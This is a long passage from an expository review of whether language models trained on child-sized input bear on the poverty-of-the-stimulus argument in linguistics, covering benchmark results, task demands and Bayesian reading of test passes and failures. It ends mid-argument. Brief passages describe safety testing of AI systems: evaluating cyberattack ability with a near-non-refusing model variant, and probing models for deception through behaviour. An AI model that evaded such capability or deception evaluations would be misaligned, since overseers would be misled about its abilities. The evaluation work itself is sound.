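| Question formation | Transformer | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| | LSTM | 53.4% | 50.6% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
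| | 5-gram | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Islands | Transformer | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| | LSTM | 74.7% | 79.0% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| | 5-gram | 58.3% | 60.8% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Binding | Transformer | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| | LSTM | 49.8% | 51.7% | 55.4% | 75.9% |
| | 5-gram | 45.3% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 43.4% |
| *Wanna* | Transformer | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% |
| | LSTM | 65.3% | 78.1% | 63.6% | 82.1% |
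| | 5-gram | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.6% | 73.6% |

Trained on only 10 million words with no direct evidence of the rules, the transformers scored significantly above chance on all four. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models picked up structural regularities from indirect evidence. The 5-gram scores cast doubt on this for two of the rules. On question formation, the 5-gram model beat the transformer at every size. On *wanna*, it matched the transformer at 10 million words and beat it at 30 million. A 5-gram model has no representation of a main clause, so it must have scored above chance by using local word patterns, and the transformers could have done the same.

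The transformers' scores on questions also fell slightly as the corpus grew. Training on Wikipedia gave higher scores (59% to 61%) than training on child-oriented text (52% to 56%), although Yang and colleagues write that child-oriented text was better for question formation. Edited prose seems to have helped with this rule, but it didn't help with *wanna*, a word that hardly ever appears in Wikipedia.

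The binding scores average results on two requirements. One concerns distance, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself." The other concerns structural position. In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" must refer to "dad", because "girl" is only part of the phrase "the girl's dad". After training on 100 million words, the transformers scored 91% on distance but only 55% on structural position.

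Yang and colleagues describe binding scores as levelling off at about 75%, whereas children reach about 90% by the age of six. The transformers' average was still rising at 100 million words, but a much larger corpus would probably not have raised it far. GPT-2, which has the same design and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 77.5%, and still only 59% for structural position.

Restoring the direct examples at their natural rate made no consistent difference. For question formation, this result is uninformative because the models had hardly learned the rule with or without the examples.

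Yang and colleagues also gave transformers three biases meant to help them learn from the 10-million-word corpus. One model was trained on strings of nested brackets before English. Another favoured nearby words early in training, a preference that gradually faded. The third was trained with automatically produced diagrams of sentence structure. It did best on broad grammar tests and improved on questions and binding, but not on islands. Bracket training helped with islands only when combined with the preference for nearby words. No single bias closed the gap with children across all four rules.

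### What counts as a positive result

One reason to accept any score above chance is that children make mistakes too. In the studies Yang and colleagues cite, children aged four to four and a half scored 57.5% on binding, and nobody concludes that they have learned nothing about it.

A large test can make a tiny margin statistically significant. The transformers' 52.8% on binding counts as above chance, although they chose the wrong sentence in almost half the pairs. The 5-gram model's success on questions shows that a model may beat chance by a clearer margin without having learned the rule. A positive result should at least beat a baseline of that kind.

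An adult-level mark suits the existence proof better. Bazin and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold a model of a child to this mark because children process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Their 90% mark reflects the scores of individual adults. The majority judgment of the human raters was correct 96% of the time, so an even stricter mark would be defensible.

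A model can match adults on average without having learned every rule, so the standard should apply to each rule separately. Warstadt and Bowman counted a model as near-human on one of BLiMP's 12 categories if its score came within two percentage points of people's. Models trained on 100 million words met this standard in at most two categories, and those trained on 10 million in one. A model trained on 30 billion words met it in six.

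Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that the timing of learning also matters. Children master word order and many word endings very early, but the passive and some other constructions much later. A test given after 100 million words of training cannot show whether a model learned the early rules as early as children do.

One example is the English past tense. Children learn to add "-ed" at around three, when they know only about 300 verbs. A neural network by Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell also learned the rule, but from more than 3,000 verbs. The network may not have needed that many, but its success doesn't show whether a similar learner could find the rule from a three-year-old's vocabulary.

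A model meant as a theory of how children learn can reasonably be expected to learn rules in the same order as children and make the same mistakes along the way. BabyLM entrants now have to submit copies of their models from different points in training, which makes such comparisons possible. An existence proof doesn't need this much, because a model that learned in a different order or made different mistakes would still show that the knowledge can be acquired. But the model does have to learn each rule from no more words than children have heard by the time they know it. If children know a rule after 30 million words, a model that needs 100 million has had an advantage.

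The most suitable standard for an existence proof is therefore a child's level of command of a particular rule, reached with no more language than the child has heard. Comparisons with PoSH-Bench can only be rough, because the children in the cited studies acted out sentences or produced their own instead of choosing between two. Those studies report the following scores:

| Rule | Younger children | Older children |
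|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3;2 to 4;7) | 80% (4;7 to 5;11) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4;0 to 4;6) | 89.4% (6;0 to 6;6) |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |
| Islands: adjuncts | 67% (3) | 78% (4) |

An age written as 3;2 means three years and two months. An adjunct is an optional phrase such as "after seeing Jack". A child producing a question has more than two options, so the 38% for questions is not worse than guessing.

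The transformers clearly miss this standard on question formation and on the structural half of binding. They also miss it on islands formed by relative clauses, where they scored between 37% and 44% with up to 50 million words. They did best on adjunct islands, scoring 86% after 30 million words and 91% after 50 million, above the figure for four-year-olds, but the 5-gram model scored 83% and 82%. Yang and colleagues also cite a stricter test by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues, in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn adjunct islands.

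## Why a failure is hard to interpret

The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained hardly learned how English forms questions, but it does not follow that children need an innate rule to learn this. A model can fail to acquire knowledge that is perfectly learnable, for several reasons:

- It lacks an advantage that people have, such as grounding or conversation.
- Its architecture or its training objective suits the rule badly. The training objective is the measure that training improves, such as accuracy at predicting the next word.
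- Its training stops too early or contains too little language.
- The test has task demands, meaning that it requires something besides the target knowledge. Following an instruction is one example, and copying a long sentence without a slip is another.

Neural studies of question formation contain examples of all four.

### Turning statements into questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, extended their earlier experiment to find which features of a network lead it to learn the main-clause rule. In each model, an encoder read a statement word by word, and a decoder then produced either the same statement or the matching question, depending on an instruction at the end of the input.

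The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. The networks were trained to copy statements such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never to turn such statements into questions, so every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. For the new questions, the main-clause rule moves "do" to the front, and the move-the-first rule moves "don't".

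McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question. Most networks almost never produced a whole question correctly, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. Scoring the whole sentence would have failed networks that had picked the right auxiliary.

They trained 100 networks of each of nine designs, which combined three types of recurrent unit with two kinds of attention or none. One design could not do the basic task. Six more often produced the first auxiliary. The other two more often produced the correct one, with median scores of 78% and 64%. Scores for the design with the 64% median ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on each network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. A researcher who had trained a single network of that design could have reported a clear failure or a clear success.

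A preference for the right auxiliary might also come from common word sequences, as in the bigram study, so the networks also had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. "Swims" agrees with the subject, "zebra", while "swim" agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". All eight ordinary designs that could do the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun at least 96% of the time, including the two that had done well on questions.

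One kind of network passed both tests, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The researchers gave it a tree diagram of each sentence's correct grammatical structure, and its computations followed that tree. An ordinary network whose text marked the same structure with brackets failed (35% and 0%), as did a network built to follow trees of the wrong shape (5% and 7%).

McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require built-in syntactic structure, at least when a learner has only text. They added that people may be more inclined than networks to apply the same structure across different constructions. They also noted that the training data left out intonation and the real-world setting of speech, and that these cues might allow a learner with more general biases to succeed.

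### A change of training objective

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, kept the same question data and changed what the networks had to predict. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by an instruction and the matching question, makes a sequence of 21 words and symbols. A language model has to predict all of them, so training reduces this sum:

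loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀)]

In sequence-to-sequence training, which McCoy and colleagues had used, the training objective includes only the last ten terms. These are the terms for the question itself, so the network is not trained to predict the statement.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Only language modelling did well on every task. It averaged about 75% on both English questions and tense, and reached 100% in some runs. Changing the networks' size and shape did not bring the other objectives up to the level of language modelling on English questions, where the best of them averaged 60%. Recurrent networks also generalized by structure on questions when trained as language models and failed when trained sequence-to-sequence, so the transformer architecture cannot be the whole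 explanation.

The length of training also mattered. The language models scored perfectly on familiar kinds of sentence long before they applied the main-clause rule to new ones, a delay that Shikhar Murty and colleagues had discovered earlier. Anyone who stopped training once the models had mastered their training examples would have recorded a failure.

The 2020 failures are still evidence that certain networks, trained to convert one sentence into another, do not prefer rules based on structure. But they did not show that a network needs built-in trees, and the later experiments refute that idea for this artificial language.

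The success is also limited. The models went through 100,000 artificial examples 24 times, and children find the rule far more reliably than the models, which averaged 75% across runs. Ahuja and colleagues also regard the language-modelling objective as a source of inductive bias. They suggest that it favours structure because a grammar with phrases is often the simplest account of whole sentences, even when a rule about word order is the simplest account of one auxiliary. The existence-proof argument would then require people to have a bias at least as helpful, which is plausible because there is evidence that people predict upcoming words as they listen and read.

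### Learning from speech to children

The training objective can't explain a failure that Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, reported. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in 8.5 million words of speech to North American children. The models predicted unseen speech better than a 5-gram model did, and they did well on many of the points of grammar in a general test. The researchers then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and compared the models' scores for six possible questions, including these:

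- Did the dog who has seen a boy try?
- Has the dog who has seen a boy try?
- Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?

The first option is correct, but the models favoured only one of the six less often. They most often favoured the second, which puts the first auxiliary at the front and deletes the other one. The third puts the right auxiliary at the front but doesn't delete it from its old position, a mistake that children also make. The first and third options together accounted for only 26% of the LSTMs' preferences and 27% of the transformers'.

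Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to produce questions, using 10,870 statement-question pairs from recorded speech. On ordinary questions, the networks almost always chose the right first word. When the two rules gave different answers, the networks' answers fitted the move-the-first rule better. Some answers depended on particular words. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually chose the same one regardless of its position. Pretraining on next-word prediction helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse.

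The two models' failure is a counterexample to the strong claim that any learner which captures the statistical patterns in children's input will also find the main-clause rule. It does not settle whether only a learner with a bias towards structure can succeed, or whether some general-purpose learners can and these two cannot. Yedetore and colleagues lean towards the first view. They argue that LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners of language available, and so the most likely to learn from clear evidence if the input contained any.

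They also write that failure on their test supports stronger conclusions than success, the reverse of Warstadt and Bowman's view. The two views are compatible because they concern different conclusions. A model that does badly on questions children master is not learning as children do, but one that does well might be relying on a shortcut. Warstadt and Bowman were asking what people need in order to learn, and we can infer much less about that from a model's failure.

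This failure has several possible explanations. The amount of training text was slightly below the low end of what American children hear by age three. The models also had no access to what the sentences were about. Yang and colleagues cite later work by Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim in which training networks on meaning improved their performance on question formation, although most positive results in this field come from artificial data.

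### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge a person has, from performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." The sentence is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died, but people struggle with it because their working memory is limited. People also break rules they know, as when someone in a hurry says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table."

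In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines as well. When a machine fails where a person succeeds, it may lack the ability, or the task may prevent it from showing that ability. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers can give machines human limits, give people the limits of machines, or adapt the task to each.

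In one of his examples, image-recognition programs confidently give object labels to images that look like television static to people. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could simply say that they saw static. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to pick the label a machine would give, and the participants chose the machine's answer more often than chance. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision had come from the difference in their tasks.

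A similar problem arises when researchers test a language model's grammar by asking it questions. A researcher can ask the model which of two sentences is better English, or can check which one it gives a higher probability. To answer the question, the model must understand a request about language and express a judgment, in addition to having the grammar. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Measuring probabilities generally gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the wording of the question moved further from ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers to such questions are not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar.

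Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern in analogies, reasoning problems, word prediction and grammar. Models did worse when they had to produce an answer or judge a sentence explicitly than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to given options. The gap was widest for models with fewer adjustable weights and less training. This matters for the existence proof because models trained on a child's amount of text are in that group. However, a model without the target knowledge is also more likely to get the right answer when it only has to choose between two options. A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge the more often a model that has it would pass.

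Ziv and colleagues doubt that the distinction applies to language models at all. They see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a model handles difficult sentences, as it does for people. This is reasonable for a single probability measurement, but less convincing for newer models that work through intermediate steps before answering, since these often do better when they can take more steps.

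An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues also shows why a failure is hard to interpret. They took a network partway through training, when it chose the correct auxiliary only 30% of the time, and looked for attention heads, the components that calculate attention, to switch off. Switching off one set of heads, with no other change to the network, raised its score to 100%. When they switched off a different set instead, the network followed the move-the-first rule perfectly and scored 0%.

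The search for the successful set was guided by the right answers to 100 of the test examples. But the same procedure found nothing in networks with random weights, which suggests that training had created the part that followed the correct rule. The network's poor score did not reveal that part. Still, to say that the network had acquired the rule would overstate the result, because it also contained the wrong rule and mostly followed that one.

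The form of a test can also greatly affect the scores of the most capable models. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). The adaptation may have removed an obstacle unrelated to reasoning, in which case the standard score understated the model's ability, or it may have done part of the reasoning for the model, in which case the perfect score overstated it.

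A model that fails to help with a cyberattack in a safety test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, lacked a useful tool or needed more attempts. An attacker could get around any of the last three obstacles. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI therefore aims to measure everything an adversary could get out of a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, the company's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because different prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more of them.

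### Failures with more text than a child hears

Removing obstacles before a test makes a failure more informative. Nobody can build the fully equipped model that the symmetric case requires, but researchers can rule out particular explanations for a failure, such as too little training text.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, took this approach with two exceptions to the rules about islands. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" belongs in the empty position after "with". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position the gap. A gap inside an island is normally unacceptable, but a second gap elsewhere can rescue it:

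- Parasitic gap: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is acceptable. With "annoy you soon", it is not.
- Across-the-board movement: "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is acceptable, because both halves contain a gap. With "annoy you soon", only the first half does, and Lan and colleagues count the sentence as unacceptable.

The seven models tested ranged from one trained on the equivalent of ten months of a child's input to one trained on the equivalent of more than 36,000 years. Each test item compared the probabilities a model gave to the acceptable next word ("soon") and the unacceptable one ("you"). All seven models handled a simple gap correctly.

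Across thousands of such items, GPT-3 scored 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. The other models scored at most 18.1% on the first and 30.1% on the second, well below chance, because they usually favoured the wrong word.

This might only mean that "you" is a common word, so Lan and colleagues also used a more forgiving measure. They calculated how strongly each model favoured the gap:

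Δ = surprisal of the word that fills the gap − surprisal of the word that leaves it open

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. A model now passed if Δ was larger in a sentence with a filler ("I know who …") than in a matching one without ("I know that …"). A general tendency to give "you" a high probability affects both sentences and largely cancels out. Most scores rose, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model trained on even more text, did convincingly well. GPT-2 stayed below 80% after training on the equivalent of 730 years of input.

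The networks might still have been incapable of learning the pattern from any text. To check this, Lan and colleagues retrained the transformer that had learned from Wikipedia, after adding 200 sentences that illustrated the two constructions:

| | Favours the acceptable word: before | After | Favours a gap more when there is a filler: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3% | 5.3% | 14.4% | 65.5% |
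| Across-the-board movement | 13.7% | 35.8% | 56.7% | 97.2% |

A network that improves this much from a few added examples was not simply unable to learn. Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the original text contained too little evidence, which supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

The retraining makes this failure more informative than the earlier ones, but it is weak evidence. It used one training run, and by the stricter measure the network still got almost every parasitic gap wrong. The added sentences also resemble the test sentences. The training text included "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", and the test included "I know who John's talking to is about to bother soon". Their structures differ, as Lan and colleagues intended, but a network could improve by learning that sentences beginning "I know who John's" tend to end in a verb and "soon".

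### Models as proxies for other theories

Ziv and colleagues reject the idea that language models are themselves good theories of human language. They consider a more cautious position, which they call the proxy view, in which a model stands in for some other theory that gives the mind weaker linguistic biases than Chomsky's followers propose. If the model learns a pattern from realistic input, a person as described by that theory could probably learn it too. If the model fails, the theory loses the support that a success would have given it.

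Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on parasitic gaps, across-the-board movement and a third pattern. In the third, English speakers accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?", although both are fine without "that". Ziv and colleagues cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children, which contained two questions like the acceptable one and none like the other. Children therefore hear little evidence that only the first is allowed.

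Seven of the models favoured the unacceptable version in most items, for all three patterns. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-3b, which had trained on about nine trillion tokens. The researchers estimate that a child would need more than 800,000 years to hear that much. They conclude that current models do not support the proxy view on these patterns.

The evidence supports that modest conclusion. Arguing against a theory without linguistic biases would also require showing that the models are good proxies for it. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to judge, because supporters of the proxy view have not said which theory they have in mind. A different learner, also without linguistic biases, might succeed on the same text. Lan and colleagues also accept this possibility, but think it more likely that the text is too poor.

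Defenders of the models can also point to what the models do learn. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 survey, describes experiments in which LSTMs were sensitive to the link between fillers and gaps and to some islands. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports that modern models respond to islands in joined phrases much as people do, including differences between particular words. Interventions in the models' internal computations also showed that the ordinary mechanism for linking fillers and gaps operates in these phrases but is blocked when the phrase is an island. These successes concern the basic restriction, however, while Lan and colleagues tested its exceptions.

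Some of the test sentences also had a flaw. In "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon", a reader can take "who" as the person who will annoy you, which makes the supposedly unacceptable sentence much more acceptable. Ziv and colleagues noticed an unintended reading in some of the sentences and replaced "who" with "which boys", which cannot be the subject of "is". The smaller models still failed, so the flaw does not explain the result.

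### Whether newer models pass

Larger models do better. Besides LLaMA's success, Ziv and colleagues mention that recent versions of ChatGPT appear to handle the pattern with "that". They suggest this may be due to far more training text, human guidance after the main training, or linguistics papers in the training text that discuss these very sentences.

Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and other models to rate each sentence in 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 100% on English parasitic gaps. On across-the-board movement, its ratings matched the expected ones for 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones.

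These ratings are hard to compare with Lan and colleagues' probabilities, and the perfect score on parasitic gaps should be read with some caution. Johnsen first lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, then says that such sentences should generally count as well formed. The study also reports perfect scores on yes/no questions, but its example of an ungrammatical one is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" A model could reject that question without having learned which auxiliary to move, because "had" does not belong in the sentence.

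GPT-4 dates from 2023, and neither Johnsen nor Ziv and colleagues tested the leading models of 2026. Those models train on so much text that even a clear pass by one of them would not change the argument about children. But it would make it harder to argue that the smaller models failed because neural networks cannot represent these patterns.

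## What a pass is worth when the knowledge is not needed

Successes can mislead too. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues raised three objections to the third premise, that passing the test requires the target knowledge.

A model might pass a test in a way that no person would. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Three years later the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed, so sums that would have been a good test of a child's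 arithmetic didn't test his.

The task might also fail to reflect how children acquire language. Some researchers train a model further on labelled sentences before testing it. Warstadt and Bowman report the common criticism that this makes it hard to tell what the model already knew. The past-tense network raises a similar problem because it needed ten times as many verbs as a child does. In such cases the model may have the knowledge, but its success shows little about how a child could acquire it.

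Finally, the test might not involve the structural property that matters. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla", the verb comes straight after the noun it agrees with, so a learner that only knows which words tend to follow each other could pass without any notion of a subject.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test can be valid for people and invalid for models. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions, called a keystone set, that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still answer them all correctly. The keystone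 set is a valid test of a model only if any misunderstanding the model could have is one that a person could have.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they made errors in about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example and just over a quarter of those that involved recognizing one. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Some of the errors may also have been slips, like those of a person who knows what a haiku is but miscounts the syllables.

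### From proof to probability

If a model without the knowledge could never pass, a single pass would prove that the model had it. Once such a model can pass, the proof collapses, and what remains is a question of probability. The answer depends on two numbers:

- s, the pass rate with the knowledge, is the probability that a system which has the target knowledge passes the test.
- f, the pass rate without the knowledge, is the probability that a system which lacks it passes.

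In practice f is usually above 0 and s is usually below 1, so a single result proves little, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Task demands reduce s. In an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a model may give a wrong answer about the letters in "strawberry" because it processes the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds here are the probability that the model has the knowledge divided by the probability that it lacks it. A result changes them as follows:

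odds after a pass = odds before × s / f

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Doctors interpret diagnostic tests in the same way. They call s the sensitivity of a test, 1 − f its specificity, and the two multipliers its likelihood ratios. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* explains that these ratios are largely independent of how common the disease is. When the test is of a language model, the ratios likewise describe the test, so people who start with different opinions about the model can use the same ones.

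Suppose s is greater than f, so that a pass counts in favour of the knowledge. A pass then multiplies the odds by s/f, and a failure divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − s). The pass moves the odds further if:

s / f > (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Multiplying both sides by f(1 − s) gives:

s(1 − s) > f(1 − f)

s − f > s² − f²

s − f > (s − f)(s + f)

Since s − f is positive, we can divide by it, which leaves:

s + f < 1

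A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure exactly when the two pass rates add up to less than 1, and weaker when they add up to more than 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.2 probability of having the knowledge (odds of 0.25), and that there are two tests for it. Many models that have the knowledge fail the demanding test, as do almost all that lack it. Nearly every model that has the knowledge passes the lenient test, but so do half of those that lack it.

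| | Demanding test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| f | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| s + f | 0.62 | 1.45 |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 30 | 1.9 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| Probability after a failure | 0.09 | 0.02 |

On the demanding test, a pass makes it likely that the model has the knowledge, while a failure only halves the already low probability that it does. On the lenient test, a failure almost rules the knowledge out, but a model that passes is still more likely to lack the knowledge than to have it.

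Warstadt and Bowman preferred positive results because such results are easier to generalize to humans. Whether the model has the knowledge is a separate question. A model can pass a lenient test without the knowledge, so on that question a failure is better evidence than a pass.

Tests like the lenient one are familiar in medicine. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* describes a trial that quizzed doctors on a test with 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The chance of disease was 33% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, so the test was better for ruling the disease out than for confirming it.

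Doctors have a rule of thumb that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* criticizes this rule for ignoring the test's false positive rate and how common the disease is. The same mistake is possible when testing models. If models with the knowledge pass 95% of the time (s = 0.95) and models without it pass 90% of the time (f = 0.9), a failure only halves the odds that a model has the knowledge, because models without it rarely fail either.

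### What makes f high

On a test of 500 minimal pairs with a pass mark of 60%, a model that guesses will pass fewer than one time in 100,000, but a model that uses a shortcut that works on most of the pairs will pass nearly every time. On a long test, f is therefore roughly the probability that a model without the knowledge has learned such a shortcut. Adding more pairs of the same kind barely lowers it.

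Ziv and colleagues call the usual pass criterion for minimal pairs "an extremely lenient notion of success", partly because a model can pass even if it gives the unacceptable sentence a higher probability than other, acceptable sentences. Leniency tends to raise both s and f. Unless researchers have ruled out the likely shortcuts, minimal-pair tests may well be better at showing that a model lacks some knowledge than that it has it.

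In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) states a related requirement that doesn't assign a probability to the hypothesis. If a method had practically no chance of exposing a claim's flaws, data that agree with the claim are poor evidence for it. She discusses an experiment in which people and image-recognition networks learned to sort objects by how their parts were arranged. The networks seemed to do as well as people until the experimenters rearranged the same parts, for instance by moving the upper part below the other. People then put the object in a different category, but the networks didn't. The earlier trials could not have revealed this difference, because a network could pass them just by identifying the parts.

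In reply to Mayo's discussion of his work, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers gave the further example of Centaur, a language model meant to simulate human behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's responses better than established cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and his co-workers changed the materials in a memory task, it often recalled 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. The original comparisons measured how well Centaur predicted unseen responses from the same experiments, which it could do without a human-like memory.

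Researchers can also estimate directly how many correct answers come from the intended knowledge. Mitchell and her collaborators gave people and AI models visual puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" and "outside", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they solved a puzzle, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples but missed the concept. If the models used the rules they stated, about three in ten of their correct answers didn't depend on the concept under test. But a model could solve a puzzle one way and describe another, so the estimate is rough.

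### Several passes from one shortcut

A model that passes many tests seems more convincing than one that passes a single test. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, gives the formula for combining results:

odds after n tests = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

Ten passes on tests like the lenient one multiply the odds that the model has the knowledge by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. This raises the probability from 0.2 to more than 0.99.

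The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model has the knowledge, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the next. The tests aren't independent if one shortcut solves all ten. Suppose half of the models without the knowledge have learned such a shortcut. That half passes every test, so f for the whole set is still 0.5. Since s can't be more than 1, ten passes can at most double the odds that a model has the knowledge, and the probability can't rise above one third.

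The formula still works if each new ratio takes the earlier results into account. After one pass, f for the next test is the probability that a model without the knowledge passes it, given that it passed the first. If the same shortcut works on both tests, f is close to 1 and the second pass adds almost no evidence. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that a single simple rule can often solve more than one of the test types in a grammar benchmark, so a high average over many types may be weaker evidence than it seems. A useful second test is one on which the most likely shortcut gives the wrong answer.

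### Many models and one success

An existence proof needs only one success, so a researcher whose first model fails has good reason to try another. Each attempt is also another chance for a model without the knowledge to pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Suppose s is 0.6, f is 0.05, and we hear only that a model passed. If it was the only model tried, the odds that it has the knowledge rise by a factor of 12, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.75. Now suppose the researcher tried 20 models, and either all of them have the knowledge or none do. At least one will almost certainly pass if they all have it, but there is also a 64% chance that at least one will pass if none do. The odds therefore rise by a factor of only about 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

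We would learn much more from the full results. We would expect about one pass if none of the 20 models had the knowledge, and about 12 if they all did. One pass and 19 failures therefore suggest that models of this kind usually don't acquire the knowledge, though the one that passed might be an exception.

Repeated attempts by a single system create the same problem. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that an agent that can retry until it succeeds will eventually pass every task, as long as its chance of success on each attempt doesn't fall towards zero.

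A fresh test helps rule out luck, because a model that passed by chance has only a 5% chance of passing again. Researchers can also choose the model before seeing its results on the target rule, as Warstadt did when he used general grammar scores to pick the best of three. However, a fresh test doesn't expose a shortcut that also works on the new test.

Journals may add another round of selection. *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that peer review favours studies that find similarities between networks and people. In his reply to Mayo, Bowers wrote that reviewers and editors were still much less interested in differences. Prominent failures do get published in research on grammar, including Yedetore and colleagues' study of speech to children. But anyone counting published successes still needs some idea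 of how many attempts went unreported.

### Whether behaviour is evidence at all

Some critics of language models seem to go further and deny that good performance is any evidence of understanding. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) tries to show that this position leads to absurd conclusions. His main concern is safety testing, in which evaluators look for abilities such as deception by observing a model's behavior.

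Rushing attributes to these critics a rule he calls the overattribution heuristic, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system only if there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. The rule is meant to counter people's habit of seeing minds everywhere. For Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the relevant theoretical feature is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. For Gary Marcus, it is a kind of internal symbol that can represent hierarchical structure.

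In a crude version of the rule, passes would count for nothing while failures counted against the ability. Rushing rejects this as inconsistent. Let H mean that the system has the ability, E that it passes, and ¬E that it fails. The laws of probability require that:

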